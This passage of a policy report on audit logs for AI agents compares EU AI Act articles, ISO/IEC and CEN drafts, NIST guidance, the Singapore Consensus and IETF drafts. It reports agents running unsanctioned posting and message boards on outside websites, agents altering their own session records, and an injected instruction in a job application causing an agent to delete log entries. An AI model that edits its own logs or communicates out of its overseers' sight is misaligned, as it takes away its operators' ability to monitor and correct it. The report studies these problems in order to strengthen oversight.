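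The edit history shows what the agents wrote and when, but it doesn't include their reasoning, tool calls or instructions, so the researchers could not tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test. They note that OpenAI's internal reasoning traces would probably show much more about the agents' motives.

Attribution depended on usernames and server logs. About half of the usernames referred to OpenAI, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports, but anyone can choose such a name. The server logs were more informative. Almost all the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI began reading the pages on 21 June, the day before the activity stopped. The timing suggests that OpenAI found the posts and intervened, but a visitor log cannot show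 what the visitors did next.

OpenAI later acknowledged the wiki case. Before the researchers published their findings, it told Reuters that it could not respond properly to a report it had not been allowed to read. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. Von Arx and colleagues also think the two cases involved different agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this showed a need for mandatory rules.

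### Agents that nobody has identified

Other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. METR cites an example from a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cybersecurity tests.

By 10 September, volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds are a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. The volunteers can read the posts but usually cannot tell which company ran the agents. The site owners' IP address logs might narrow the search to a cloud provider. To identify the session behind a post, someone would have to match the post with a transcript or network log that the agents' operator still holds.

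## What laws and standards ask of agent logs

An operator can delete its agents' logs unless a law or a contract requires it to keep them. The EU's AI Act will set a minimum for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The coding agent in the running example would probably fall outside that class. Standards bodies are writing the technical details for the Act, and several other groups have proposed rules specifically for agents.

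### Recording and retention under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German technology association VDE, lists three purposes for these logs: helping to identify risks and substantial modifications, letting the provider monitor the product after its release, and letting the deployer monitor its operation.

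Article 12 lists specific events only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events serve the three purposes. The article doesn't mention tool calls, commands or network connections. If an agent ranked job applicants, its provider might decide that logging each ranking is enough. But if the agent had looked up an applicant's social media page first, the deployer would need a record of that too.

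Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be too short if a high-risk system relied on them as its log.

These two articles cover only logs under a company's control, so they can leave gaps. For example, a company that builds a hiring agent on another firm's model may have no access to that firm's record of the agent's web searches.

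The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Whether the Act covers a system that alters its own log

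None of these articles specifies which component must write the log or expressly forbids the recorded system from changing it. These omissions can be interpreted in two ways.

The drafters may have assumed that a system would not interfere with its own logs. Article 12 treats logging as a capability of the system, and the retention articles refer to logs the system generates. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit the system's vulnerabilities. An agent with permission to edit a log is not a third party and may not need to exploit anything to change it. On this reading, a provider could comply with Article 12 even if the agent could rewrite the log, as long as the system made the entries automatically.

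The word "automatic" doesn't rule out self-reports either. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft European standard for Article 12, defines "automatic" as functioning without human intervention under specified conditions. The status field that agents filled in during Advani's tests would meet this definition.

The other reading is that Article 15 already covers interference. It also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, consistent performance throughout the system's life, and resilience to errors and faults within the system. An agent's deletion of log entries could count as such a fault. An outsider could also cause the deletion, for example by hiding an instruction to the agent in a job application. Qin and colleagues have shown that agents can alter session records they have access to, so a provider would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

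The second reading fits the purpose of Article 12 better, because a deployer cannot reliably monitor a system through a log that the system can rewrite. But it supports only a duty to protect the log, and the provider can choose how to do that. Restrictive file permissions might be enough, even if the harness still wrote every entry. Neither reading requires a recorder that passes the transitive test described earlier, or clearly prevents the provider or deployer from editing a log in its own custody.

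### The standards for Article 12

Standards may settle some of these details. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the corresponding legal requirements (a *presumption of conformity*). According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification for logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act.

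In June 2026, Smith described the international standard as a final draft and the European one as open for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an undated project page from the German standards body DIN, refers to the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists its European version as a final draft. A standards catalogue gives mid-2027 as the planned publication date for both European texts, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

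ISO/IEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence* (2025) allows the logging component to be either part of the AI system or a separate system connected to it. A tool gateway or kernel recorder could therefore qualify, but so could a few lines of code in the agent's own process.

The draft requires an organisation to identify its own needs for protecting the log's integrity and confidentiality, so two companies could follow the same clause and reach very different levels of protection. It lists checking the log for tampering among the activities that logging "can" include, and in ISO standards "can" indicates a possibility, not a requirement. VDE's summary of the draft adds that an organisation's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete logs. An operator could use those rules to deny the agent all three rights, as in the earlier table of rights.

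The events that trigger logging include software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks, unwanted bias and human interventions. This list is better suited to a system that classifies or predicts than to one that acts. None of the triggers is a tool call, although the draft lists communication between a system and its components as a possible source of information. Risk determines which events are relevant, so in the running example, the log would contain the test command only if somebody had judged such commands relevant in advance.

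The draft also requires technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. An auditor could then learn whether the agent stops or carries on without a log, but this requirement alone doesn't make the agent stop.

If a harm would be irreversible, the European draft requires the provider to ensure that logs last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. For a hiring agent, this could include a human review that the agent skipped.

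However, the draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct the system's functioning from logs "automatically generated by an AI system". This is closer to the first reading of the Act, since the system still produces the evidence about itself. A later clause covers log protection.

Objections to this definition may take time to have any effect. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets the two European standards bodies skip the formal vote on an AI standard if its comment stage ends with a positive result. They can then address the comments in the next version. If they did this for the logging standard, a request for an independent recorder might not be addressed until the second edition.

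### The American and Singaporean guidance

The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the federal standards agency NIST, addresses the threat from the agent more directly. It calls for logging that resists tampering by agent systems, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. An operator could achieve this by keeping the log out of the agent's reach, even if the harness were the only writer and the operator could still edit the log.

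The centre has also worked on agent identity. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) quote the centre's view that the benefits of agents depend on understanding how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to them. The shared credential in the OpenAI incident showed that identity also matters for logs.

The companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, drawing on the practices of developers and on existing guidance. The third principle, *auditability*, means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. It divides the task as follows:

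- **Agent developers** build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did on their behalf.
- **Deployers** configure the logging for their own use, including tamper-evidence and protection of the log, and set up alerts.
- **Whoever operates the orchestration layer**, which coordinates several agents, keeps the records consistent across agents and organisations.

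This list of events suits agents much better than the one in the ISO/IEC draft. The reasoning traces should include rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions, which a boundary record can't capture. But the traces are still self-reports, and a developer that builds on another company's model may receive only incomplete summaries of them, as in AISI's tests of Astra.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The official texts they quote give weaker support for tamper-evidence. Article 12 requires automatic recording. A Chinese safety framework calls for operators to keep logs of system and user activity, and China's computer emergency response team recommends a "complete operational log audit mechanism" for OpenClaw. None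 of these passages mentions tampering.

The examples from companies go further. Google warns that logs are a target for attackers and need separate protection, and an IBM framework links every agent action to a cryptographically anchored chain of evidence. Developers may therefore be converging on similar practices before the law requires them. The Singapore Consensus has no legal force, and its main report describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

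### The Agent Audit Trail draft

None of these texts sets a single log format for agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It is an *Internet-Draft*, a working document that lasts at most six months unless renewed. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual draft, with no assigned publication stream or responsible director. The IETF has not adopted the draft, and its "Standards Track" label shows only the status its author intends.

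Each record has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent, the session, the time, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. The seven types of action include tool calls, decisions and delegation to another agent. The hash chain is mandatory, but signatures are optional. The draft also recommends storing a final hash for each session in a separate append-only system.

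The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in these records to protect privacy. The record of a tool call contains the tool's name and a fingerprint of its parameters. In the running example, an investigator would find that the agent had called the shell, but could not read the option that excluded three test files without a copy of the command from another record, such as the kernel log. The draft also stores reasoning only as an optional fingerprint, so these records alone would not satisfy the Singapore principle.

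The August version adds rules on when to write a record and who should write it. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, any agent action that changes something outside the system must be recorded before it begins and again with its outcome. This closely matches the earlier condition that a recorder store an entry before an action starts, but the draft doesn't require this for every action.

The draft's rule on who writes the record depends on how well others can verify the agent's identity. An agent may write its own log at the two lowest levels, where it has no cryptographic identity or one that it signed itself. Once an outside authority has issued its identity, the draft recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway. This ordering is questionable because it allows the weakest records for the agents that are hardest to identify. The risk of an agent's actions would be a better basis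 for the rule, since its identity is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true of an outside service, but not necessarily of a gateway that the agent's operator runs.

The signature rules are also still written as if the agent signs. The new section recommends that an independent recorder use its own key, but the verification steps check every signature against the agent's public key. Software that followed those steps literally would reject the recorder's signatures.

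The draft is an unreliable guide to the AI Act. The August version still gives 2 August 2026 as the date of full application, although the amending law had already postponed the high-risk duties. It also attributes the six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12 instead of the retention articles, and wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes. A company should check the draft's compliance checklist against the law before using it.

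Other proposals are competing for the same role. In AGTP-LOG, another draft submitted to the IETF, the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own records without the platform's key. The signer is separate from the agent at every level, but readers still have to trust the platform.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May request for the IETF to consider forming a working group that would define common records linking a user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions and the resulting actions across several organisations. The request was still marked "Proposed" at the end of May. In the related architecture draft, several parties generate records and attestation is optional.

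### The texts compared by three tests

For each law or standard, the table shows which events operators should record, whether they should protect those records from later changes, and whether the recorder should be independent of the agent.

| Text and status | Events covered | Protection against change | Independence from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: binding law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; a fixed list only for remote biometric identification | No express rule for logs; general security duties in Article 15 | Not expressly required |
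| ISO/IEC 24970: 2025 draft | Events chosen according to risk | The organisation identifies its own integrity requirements | Allowed |
| prEN 18229-1: 2026 draft | Events for the purposes of Article 12, with further requirements for some harms | A clause on log protection | Traceability relies on logs that the AI system generates |
| US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence: guidance | The reported position concerns protection, not a list of events | Resistance to tampering by agents | The agent must be unable to tamper; the reported position names no separate recorder |
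| Singapore Consensus companion report: voluntary principles | Inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces | Deployers configure tamper-evidence | The practical guidance names no separate recorder |
| Agent Audit Trail: individual draft | Seven types of action, with parameters and reasoning only as fingerprints | Mandatory hash chain; optional signatures | Recommended once an outside authority has issued the agent's identity |

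The Agent Audit Trail draft has the most explicit rule on independence but the least official standing. The rule is only a recommendation, so an agent could keep its own log at any level and still meet the format's mandatory requirements.

A deployer who wants an independent record before these laws and standards change can require one by contract. For a hiring agent, the contract could name the gateway operator as the recorder, bar the agent and its provider from altering the log, and set a retention period longer than six months. It could also give the deployer access to the model provider's search records, which the deployer might not otherwise control.
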